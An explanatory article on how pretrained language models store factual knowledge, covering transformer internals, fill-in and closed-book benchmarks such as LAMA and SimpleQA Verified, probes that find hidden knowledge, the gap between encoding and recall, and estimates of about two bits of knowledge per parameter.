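# What pretrained language models know: where the knowledge is stored, why it is hard to read, and how irrelevant text disturbs it

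## What does it mean for a language model to store knowledge?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for each word, or part of a word, that could come next. Developers make one by training a neural network on a very large collection of writing. After this first stage of training, called pretraining, the model can usually complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", although nobody entered that fact by hand. The fact must be somewhere in the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, because the model has nothing else to draw on except the prompt. But the parameters contain no entry for Germany that a person could look up, so anyone who wants to find out what a model knows has to ask it questions or examine its internal calculations while it answers.

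### From a prompt to a prediction

The standard design for these models is the decoder-only transformer, which processes text from left to right. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its parts in the order a prompt passes through them.

The program cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each of the five words in "The capital of Germany is" is one token. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, which does not depend on the surrounding words. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

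Each layer has two parts. The attention heads come first, and they move information between positions. At the position of "is", a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at "is" itself and at every earlier position. The comparison gives each position a weight, and the weights add up to one. The head then adds to the residual stream at "is" a weighted sum of transformed vectors from all these positions:

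output at position i = Σ (j ≤ i) aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, aᵢⱼ is the weight, and W is a matrix of learned parameters. A head that puts most of its weight on "Germany" copies information about that country to the end of the prompt.

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer comes next and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix to get a longer vector, applies a function that suppresses weak values, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give an idealised example of how such a layer could store a fact. One unit in the long vector becomes active when the text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, and a single large weight connects it to an output that represents "in San Francisco". A unit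 for Germany with a large weight towards Berlin would do the same for our prompt. In real models a property rarely corresponds to one unit, so the connection is spread over many weights, but the arithmetic has the same form.

After the last layer, the model uses only the residual stream at the final position, because only that position has access to the whole prompt. A last matrix turns this vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary held only "Berlin", "Munich" and "Hamburg", with logits of 9, 6 and 5, the probabilities would be 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Adding 100 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Because every head and MLP layer adds its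 output to the residual stream, researchers can calculate how much each one directly contributes to the logit of "Berlin".

### How training puts facts and grammar into the parameters

Pretraining uses the same calculation on text whose continuation is already known. When a sentence in the training data continues with "Berlin", the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "Berlin", and shifts all the parameters slightly to lower it. With the probabilities above, the penalty is 0.07. If the sentence had continued with "Hamburg", it would have been 4.1. Over a whole corpus, these small shifts favour any internal distinction that improves prediction. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a model comes to separate texts about the Golden Gate Bridge from texts about the Brooklyn Bridge if and only if the separation helps it predict the next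 token.

Language models learn facts gradually during pretraining. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracked OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, as it trained on text that included selected new facts. The probability of the right answer rose a little after each encounter with a fact and then partly fell back, so knowledge built up through repetition. The gain was largest for the wording in the training text, smaller for the same fact in other words, and smallest where the model had to combine facts. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with 1 billion parameters every 20,000 training steps and found that it kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training. The frequency of a fact in the training data did not explain this pattern on its own.

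A model also learns grammar from the same penalty. If it gives "is" a high probability after "The keys to the cabinet", it is penalized whenever the text has "are". Training has no separate stage for facts, and both kinds of knowledge end up in the same parameters. Linguistic knowledge concerns word forms, agreement and sentence structure, while factual knowledge concerns the world. The two are worth distinguishing because a sentence can get only one of them right. "The capital of Germany is Paris" is grammatical but false, and "The capital of Germany are Berlin" names the right city but uses the wrong verb form. Researchers usually write a piece of factual knowledge as a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Germany, capital, Berlin).

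Models also acquire linguistic knowledge faster than factual knowledge, at least on the evidence of older and smaller systems. *Probing Across Time* (2021) found this by testing RoBERTa, a model trained to fill gaps in sentences, at many points in its training. A survey, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), reports that models of this type learn syntactic rules within roughly the first 20% of pretraining. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) describes a progression in models trained to predict the next word. Their predictions depend at first on which words are nearby and hardly on their order, then on short word sequences, and later on sentence structure.

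### Parametric knowledge and context

Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its trained parameters alone, without documents or tools. The context is all the text in the prompt. If the prompt is "Berlin is the capital of Germany. The capital of Germany is", the answer "Berlin" is not evidence of parametric knowledge, because a model could give the same answer by copying it from the context.

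For this reason, tests of parametric knowledge leave out any passage that might contain the answer. According to *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of such tests by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), those that use questions usually take the form of closed-book question answering, in which the model receives only the question. Inside the network, knowledge from the parameters is harder to separate from information in the context. In Beckmann and Queloz's account, attention heads mainly bring in information from the context and MLP layers mainly recall it from the parameters, but heads also do some recall, and both add their results to the same residual stream.

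### Rival standards for knowing a fact

The simplest standard, used in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), counts a fact as known if the model can fill in the missing object in one sentence that expresses it, such as "Dante was born in ___". Petroni and colleagues wrote one template for each relation in their main collections of facts, inserted the subjects, and checked how highly the model ranked the correct word. We call tests of this kind, which only query a model's outputs, fill-in tests. Petroni and colleagues noticed that other templates gave better or worse results for the same relation, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what a model knows. A model that misses a fact in one wording may indeed produce it in another, but the scores may also be too high, since a model that always names the most common object for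 a relation will sometimes be correct by luck.

A stricter standard requires the model to answer correctly under every rephrasing. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need for this standard with a model that might answer "Berlin" to "The capital of Germany is" but "Hamburg" to "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". Some researchers also require correct answers on facts that follow logically from the first. The standard is hard to apply because a sentence has no fixed number of rephrasings, so a test can only sample them. A model also fails the standard if it gets a single awkward wording wrong, however many others it gets right.

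Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose to measure ranking instead. They point out that a single generated answer depends on the phrasing and on the method for picking tokens, so it is unclear which answer ought to count. Their procedure takes a question, a set of correct answers ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and a set of plausible wrong ones, and gives every answer a score, for example the probability of the model generating it. Knowledge is then a matter of degree:

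K = number of (correct, wrong) pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ number of all pairs

They average K over the rephrasings of the question, and call knowledge perfect when the average is exactly 1.

An invented model shows how these standards come apart. It has three wordings to complete, with "Berlin" as the correct answer and two wrong candidates:

| Prompt | Berlin | Hamburg | Munich | K |
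|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Germany is | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| The city which is the capital of Germany is called | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Germany has its capital in | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1 |

This model gets full credit on a fill-in test with the first prompt. It fails the rephrasing standard because its most probable answer to the second prompt is "Hamburg". It gets a high but imperfect score of 0.83 on the ranking standard.

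The model can also rank the correct answer above a wrong one and still output the wrong one. Suppose that on a fourth wording it gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.35 and the word "the" 0.40, and that after "the" it gives "port of Hamburg" a probability of 0.50. A program that always picks the most probable next token will print "the port of Hamburg". The probability of that whole answer is 0.20, so "Berlin" still ranks above it.

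Applying the ranking standard requires choosing a set of wrong answers and a source of scores. Cities drawn at random would make the task too easy, so Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from the model itself. They compared external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, with internal scores, which may use its intermediate calculations. The internal scores ranked answers better in the three models they tested. The definition also averages over rephrasings of a question, but the experiment used one wording per question to save computation, so it provides little evidence about the Berlin and Hamburg problem.

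### Whether "know" is the right word

Philosophical definitions of knowledge require more than any of these tests do. Fierro and colleagues review five, including true belief that is consistent with everything it implies, true belief with a justification, and belief that supports correct predictions. They applied several of these definitions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, using the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so it failed the consistency definition. It met the justification definition because it could explain the classification in correct steps, and the predictive definition because "mammals do not lay eggs" is almost always true.

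The same paper reports a survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. When asked whether language models know anything in practice, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Opinion may have changed since 2024. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the internal mechanisms found in recent models justify attributing understanding to them in some cases, though of a different kind from human understanding.

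Researchers can run experiments on stored facts without answering this question. From here on, "the model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany" means only that the model passed a stated test, and implies nothing about belief, justification or experience.

### Opacity, distraction and three basic tools

Opacity is the lack of a readable account of what a model stores and how it uses it. An open model can be opaque even though anyone can download its parameters, because reading them does not reveal which facts they encode. One likely reason is superposition. A layer appears to represent more properties than it has units, so a single unit often helps represent many unrelated properties.

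Distraction is a change in a model's answer caused by irrelevant context, meaning text in the prompt that gives no evidence about the answer. If a model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but switches to "Hamburg" when the prompt begins with "Hamburg has a large port", the added sentence has distracted it. A switch to "Hamburg" after "Germany moved its capital to Hamburg last year" would not be distraction, because that sentence is evidence about the answer, even though it is false. Youssef and colleagues cite several studies in which irrelevant context changed the predictions of earlier models without changing the meaning of the query.

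Three tools for looking inside a model recur throughout the research on both problems.

Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but Ferrando and colleagues caution that the model may not use this information, and that the probe may have learned the task by itself.

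Ablation switches off a component, often by setting its output to zero, to see what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the model's answer may get worse because the component was processing the language of the prompt, its subject, or the fact that it asks for a place.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. For example, we can save an activation from a run on "The capital of France is" and insert it into a run on "The capital of Germany is". If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which country is in question. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), the method shows where a signal starts to affect the output during a run, which may not be where the parameters store the fact.

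## Which facts does a model know, and how can one tell?

### The first large fill-in test

In 2019 Petroni and colleagues tested whether a pretrained model could serve as a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as triples. They assembled a set of fill-in-the-blank tests called LAMA (Language Model Analysis), with about 51,000 facts from four sources. Google-RE contains facts about births and deaths from Wikipedia. T-REx covers 41 relations from the database Wikidata. ConceptNet contains common-sense statements, such as that ravens can fly. For the last 305 items, they rewrote questions from SQuAD, a reading test, as sentences with a gap.

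Every answer is a single token, and the model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. A fact counts as known if the model ranks the right word first. BERT-large, a transformer with 340 million parameters that fills a gap using the words on both sides of it, did best overall of the six models. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of two other methods. One always gives the most common answer for the relation. The other is a conventional program that extracts triples from sentences containing the facts or, for SQuAD, searches Wikipedia.

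| Source | Facts | Most common answer | Conventional program | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | 37.5 | 17.4 |

BERT-large roughly matched the extraction program, although nobody had trained it for the task and the program had generous help with matching names. But on T-REx, BERT-large beat the fixed guess by only ten percentage points, and the margin depended on the kind of relation. For one-to-one relations such as "capital of", BERT-large got 74.5% of facts right and the fixed guess got 1.8%. For many-to-many relations, such as diplomatic ties between countries, the scores were 24.3% and 22.0%.

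The scoring was so strict that BERT-large got no credit for completing "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs", because the expected word was "dog". On T-REx, the right word was among its first ten choices for about 60% of facts. Petroni and colleagues also warned that the scores could overstate what the model knows, since it might find a right answer only because two names often occur together in its training text.

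### How much of the score was guesswork

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested whether BERT-large was recalling facts or making likely guesses. They built WIKI-UNI, a set of facts with the same 41 relations as T-REx but with every answer equally frequent within its relation. The five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its facts on average in T-REx, but only 8% in WIKI-UNI. A model that recalls individual facts should therefore spread its answers more widely on WIKI-UNI, but BERT-large hardly did. Its five most frequent answers made up 58% of its predictions on T-REx and 52% on WIKI-UNI, and its precision fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

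The researchers then hid the subject, leaving queries like "___ was born in ___", so the model's choice for the second gap could depend only on the wording. In more than half of the relations, the distribution of answers without the subject had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution of answers to the full queries.

This explains an odd result from earlier attempts to find better templates. For the relation between people and their place of work, replacing "x used to work in y" with "x was born in y" raised precision from 11% to 40%, even though the new template is about birthplace. Cao and colleagues found that the blind answers to the new template were much closer to the spread of correct answers in the test. Across the three families of templates they compared, scores were higher when this match was closer. They also found that adding a passage to the query helped mainly when the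 passage revealed the answer. Other researchers had already shown that a misleading word before a query can make the model's answers worse.

These results mean that a LAMA score cannot be treated as a count of stored facts. BERT-large may still have known some of the facts, since it was right on 16.5% of WIKI-UNI, where the best fixed guess would be right on fewer than 2%. Obscure answers may also have contributed to the drop. Spreading answers evenly brings in more of them, and Petroni and colleagues had found that BERT-large did better on objects that its training text mentioned often.

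LAMA is still used as a quick check. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compared small models trained on anonymised text with the same models trained on ordinary text. The models trained on anonymised text got between 0.7% and 3.9% of LAMA right, while those trained on ordinary text got between 12.5% and 40.3%. So the score depends on what the training text reveals about named people and places. However, the comparison cannot separate knowing facts from guessing popular answers, because anonymising a text presumably removes both the facts and the popular answers.

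### Closed-book scores

One way to reduce lucky guesses is to use questions whose answers are hard to guess. In late 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of short questions of this kind on obscure subjects. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut its 4,326 questions to 1,000 by removing wrong labels, ambiguous questions and near-duplicates. The original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. To answer one of the remaining questions, a model must give the day, month and year of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, reports on its page *SimpleQA Verified* that 22% of the answers are dates and 19% are numbers.

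Models may also decline to answer, so the score has to weigh wrong answers against missing ones. A second language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If A is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly, and B the percentage of attempted questions that it answers correctly, the score is

F1 = 2AB ÷ (A + B)

Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions. It was right on 19.2% of all questions and 54.1% of those it attempted, for an F1 of 28.3. GPT-4o attempted 97% and was right on 34.4% of all questions and 35.5% of those it attempted, for an F1 of 34.9. GPT-4o ranked higher even though a larger share of its answers was wrong. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, calls abstention under this score "neither free nor fatal" and was still using the test in August 2026.

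In the results that Haas and colleagues published in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 13 models with 55.6, followed by GPT-5 with 52.3. With search tools, models answered nearly every question correctly, which confirms that the answers can be found. More recent figures are harder to compare. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a web page that collects results from elsewhere, lists 74.0% for ERNIE 5.0 and 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, but on the original SimpleQA. It lists 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to the 55.1 that Haas and colleagues measured on the same questions, so Gemini 3 Pro appears to have gained about 15 points. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures don't cover the best systems of late 2026.

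When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they kept the test difficult by preferring those that three earlier models had all got wrong. This makes the scores useful for comparing models, but a score of 55 is not an estimate of the share of all facts that a model knows.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test that starts from questions that interest many users. Wikipedia must support every answer, so a model has probably encountered the fact in training. If the model still answers wrongly, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and failed to produce it.

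### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

The ranking standard of Gekhman and colleagues can detect some facts that a model has stored but does not output. It pairs each correct answer with each wrong one, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. One of their examples comes from Gemma 2 9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters. The question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58, which makes the question harder than it looks. The two correct candidates and four wrong ones form eight pairs.

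| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

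When answers are scored by the probability of generating them, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong candidate except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none of them, so K = 3/8, or 0.375. When the model has to judge whether a proposed answer is true, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong candidates and ties with "BMW Group", which earns no credit, while "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K rises to 0.625. Both of these are external scores. The internal score comes from a probe that reads the model's hidden state after the question and the answer. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but its highest value is only 0.465, so accepting answers only above a threshold of one half would reject the correct ones too.

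Gekhman and colleagues repeated the comparison on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average over three models, K was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best external score (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts, so the researchers had to add it to the list by hand. Under stricter conditions, which excluded questions where the model had produced another form of the correct answer, the figure was 7.2%. Picking the best of many sampled answers therefore misses some correct answers that the probe would rank first. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while adding the missing correct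 answers by hand would have raised it to 32.0%.

These results count as hidden knowledge only if the probe reads what the model has stored and adds no knowledge of its own. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training data. They also had the probe rank many answers to the same question, because a probe that judges single statements might only detect that the model is uncertain. The probe could still have learned general patterns that would help it on new questions, such as what sort of company tends to be a manufacturer. The evidence also covers only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

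### Encoding and recall

A probe needs access to a model's internal activations, which the companies behind the strongest models do not provide. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines storage by the model's behaviour alone. It distinguishes encoding (whether a fact is stored at all) from recall (whether the model can produce it when asked in different ways).

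The WikiProfile test contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten tasks for each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. In two tasks, the model receives the original Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears. It has to continue the text in one and answer a question about the bassist in the other. Four more tasks are questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist in different words, and two name Paterson and ask for the band. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these four questions.

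The model responds to each task eight times. The grade for a task is

g = correct responses ÷ (correct + incorrect responses)

and the model passes if g is above 0.5. Vague or missing answers do not count. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage tasks, and knows the fact if it passes all four plain questions. So a model that names Paterson after reading the passage, but passes only three of the plain questions, encodes the fact without knowing it.

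Calderon and colleagues gave the plain questions both with and without thinking, meaning intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. They never allowed thinking in the passage tasks, where a model might use it to work out an answer that it had not stored. The possible outcomes form five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
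| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

In fewer than 0.5% of cases, a model knew a fact without thinking but failed both passage tasks. The researchers excluded these cases.

They graded about 4.5 million responses from 13 Google and OpenAI models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without thinking. Thinking reduced this to 11–12%. Model size mainly affected encoding, as expected if a model's capacity for facts depends on its parameter count. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

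Part of the gap between encoding and knowing follows from the definitions, because encoding a fact requires passing at least one of two tasks, while knowing it requires passing four out of four. A model that passed each task with an independent probability of 0.9, whether or not it saw the passage, would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because a model that passes one wording of a question will probably pass the other. But because of this effect, a 30-point gap between the two measures does not by itself mean that 30% of the facts are stored but inaccessible.

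### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues sorted facts by how often people visit the Wikipedia pages they come from, and compared the bottom fifth with the top fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers usually attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of capacity, but these figures suggest that a large model stores most rare facts and has trouble recalling them. The contrast between encoding and recall is weaker than it looks, because nearly all facts pass the encoding test, so even a large difference in difficulty produces only a small difference in encoding scores.

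Reversed questions offer a fairer comparison, because answers in both directions are judged by the same standard. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer "What is B?" A model might name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played their first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there. Later researchers have attributed this to the left-to-right training objective, the dynamics of training, or text that mentions the two names mostly in one order.

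In WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. But in the multiple-choice versions, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

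The multiple-choice results show only that some part of the fact remains available when the question is reversed. To choose among four names, a model only needs a link between the correct name and the names in the question, and it may not have stored how they are related. Some wrong options are also easy to exclude. For example, the choices for Paterson's band include Friends Again, which the question identifies as the former band of the other three members.

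### What thinking adds

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but did not know directly. It recovered only 5–20% of the facts that the model had not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Among encoded facts, thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2.

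These gains are surprising because the questions need no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. One is that thinking might only make the answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by chance. More variety alone should not make a model more consistent, but the models trained to think gave the correct answer in a larger share of their eight responses. The larger Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, became less consistent, and variety does seem to be the main effect for them.

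Thinking might also let a model infer the answer from other facts. Someone who knows that Oasis formed in Manchester, and that the Boardwalk was a club there where new bands played, could guess the venue of the first gig. Or thinking might help a model retrieve the fact by generating related details that make the answer more probable. Calderon and colleagues favour retrieval, because thinking helps much more with encoded facts than with others, and a single stored fact is enough to answer each question. They acknowledge that this does not exclude inference. A model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer the answer.

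### Does completing a passage prove storage?

All of these conclusions depend on the passage tasks, and there are two reasons to doubt that passing one shows that the model has stored a fact.

A model might guess a fact it has not stored. The passage, usually about 100 words long, stops before the answer but can narrow down the possibilities. For example, the passage about the band Love and Money gives the band's city, the year it formed and the names of the other three founders before it mentions the bassist. To limit guessing, Calderon and colleagues switched thinking off and had a language model select only facts that it judged impossible to guess from the passage. The smallest Gemma 3 model failed to encode 85% of the facts, so fluency alone is evidently not enough to guess the answer from most passages. But larger models are better at inference as well as storage, and may be able to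 infer more from the same passage. Passages about events after the end of a model's training would give a direct estimate of guessing, because the model could not have stored those facts.

The other doubt is that a model might have memorised the words without storing a fact it can use. Wikipedia is a standard part of training data, and a model may complete one of its sentences by rote. Calderon and colleagues accept this and describe their measure as encoding through memorisation. Some of their recall failures may therefore involve sentences that the model can recite but whose facts it cannot use. The multiple-choice results are some evidence against this explanation, since models can often pick the correct answer there without the passage. Where a model has memorised only the words, more training on varied wordings might help, but better retrieval of stored facts might not.

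The study also found that wording made little difference to overall success rates. None of 104 comparisons between formal and conversational versions of the questions showed a significant effect. These comparisons don't settle the problem of the model that answers "Berlin" to one wording and "Hamburg" to another, because two wordings can have the same success rate even if the model fails on different facts with each.

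The 95–98% figure covers only facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, each with a single answer that does not change over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the responses, although a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with its grades 98.2% of the time. Calderon and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for other sources. On SimpleQA Verified, whose questions are more obscure, GPT-5 answered only 50.9% correctly, and it may never have stored some of the answers.

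Many little-known facts do not have a single agreed answer either. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on facts with several verified accounts. A response is complete if it contains all of them, partial if it contains only some, and failed if it contains none or includes a wrong one. The completeness score is the number of complete responses divided by the total number of complete and partial responses. A model with 30 complete, 20 partial and 50 failed responses would score 60%, even though it fully answered only 30% of the questions.

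## How many facts fit in a model's parameters?

In the Gemma 3 family, the larger models stored more facts, which suggests that the number of parameters limits how much a model can know. Researchers measure that limit in bits, a unit that works for facts of every kind. One bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options.

### Counting a fact in bits

Suppose a person was born in one of 1,024 towns, all equally likely. A yes-or-no question can halve the list, and ten questions reduce it to one town, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Storing the birthplace therefore takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A fact with two equally likely values takes 1 bit, and a fact that follows from another fact takes no extra bits. If half of all people came from the same town, a birthplace would take fewer than 10 bits on average, because guessing that town first would be right half the time.

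A model can also store part of a fact. If it gives the right town a probability of 1/4, it is missing −log₂(1/4) = 2 of the fact's 10 bits and has stored the other 8. The number of missing bits is the penalty used in pretraining, calculated with a base-2 logarithm.

### Two bits per parameter

Nobody knows how many bits of fact an ordinary training corpus contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore trained models on biographies of invented people. A program drew each person's details at random from fixed lists, so the information in a biography is easy to calculate:

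| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds no information because the employer determines it. Names add a little information, because the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data. With 10 million people, this takes log₂(160/10) = 4 bits per person.

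The program expressed each detail with one of 50 sentence templates and shuffled the sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers from scratch on these texts alone. They then added up each model's penalties on the words that carry facts and ignored the rest. In a sentence about someone's education, only the name of the university counts. The result is a capacity ratio:

R = (bits in the facts − bits still missing) ÷ number of parameters

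A model with 100 million parameters that has stored 220 million bits has a ratio of 2.2.

The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and the data covered between 10,000 and 10 million people. After each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. When the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, models learned it almost perfectly. The depth and width of the network made little difference, and even models without MLP layers came close to 2 bits. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 after training barely reduced capacity, but using 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

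At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, enough for 294 million of these biographies, not counting the names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this also exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, but that comparison is much less certain. They estimate that the two sources contain 20.5 billion words, and the comparison assumes that each word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average. The 14-billion-bit figure is also an extrapolation, because a 7-billion-parameter model is 14 times the size of the largest one in the main experiment.

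### How repetition changes the figure

With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, the ratio fell to about 1 bit per parameter, so the same 7-billion-parameter model would hold only 7 billion bits. An exposure is one appearance of a fact, in any wording, so a single pass through a large corpus may include thousands of exposures to a well-known fact. A model stores facts less efficiently when the corpus seldom mentions them.

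Other text in the corpus can reduce how much a model stores about useful facts. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li took seven eighths of the training text from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or never. The models learned almost nothing about these people, but after 100 exposures to the useful facts, they had stored as little as one twentieth of what models stored without the extra text. Even after 300 exposures, they had stored only a third as much as models that saw the useful facts 100 times without the extra text. When the extra text repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, it did not reduce how much the models stored about the useful facts.

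Allen-Zhu and Li removed much of the damage by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as one might put "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. The loss of capacity after 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, although the model was given no indication in training that the token marked useful text.

Rare real-world facts are also harder to store. He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, further trained four pretrained models on 46 million Wikidata triples. The largest, LLaMA-2-13B, scored 81.6% on a sample of these triples, with partial credit for partly matching answers. All four models did worse on rare entities and relations than on popular ones.

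LLaMA-2-13B's errors probably didn't come from a lack of space. The triples involve 10.5 million entities, so picking the right object takes at most about 23 bits, and all 46 million triples take at most about 1.1 billion. At 2 bits per parameter, 13 billion parameters could hold 26 billion bits. The entities' names also need some space, and pretraining had already used part of the model's capacity, but too little repetition seems a likelier cause. In a smaller trial with 426,000 triples, He and colleagues repeated the triples that were hardest for the model more often than the rest. The model then reached 95% exact answers after about 32,000 training steps instead of 50,000.

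### Facts that a model has seen in only one wording

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested models that saw one fixed biography per person 1,000 times. These models stored slightly less than 2 bits per parameter, so they could complete the biographies almost as well as the other models. But Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that almost none of the knowledge learned this way is extractable, meaning the model cannot use it to answer questions.

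To test extraction, they take a model already trained on the biographies and train it further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?" They then ask it about the other half. Models trained on varied wordings of each biography could answer questions about nearly all the facts that they could complete in a biography. Only models at the limit of their capacity did noticeably worse, by a factor of 1.2. When each biography had only one wording, the success rate was close to zero.

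One plausible reason is that a model can predict the birthday in a fixed text from the whole run of words before it, without linking the date to the name alone. Varied wording breaks up these runs. Models also stored slightly more knowledge from 1,000 different versions of a biography than from 1,000 copies of one version, because a model that reads only copies uses some of its parameters to store the sentence structure.

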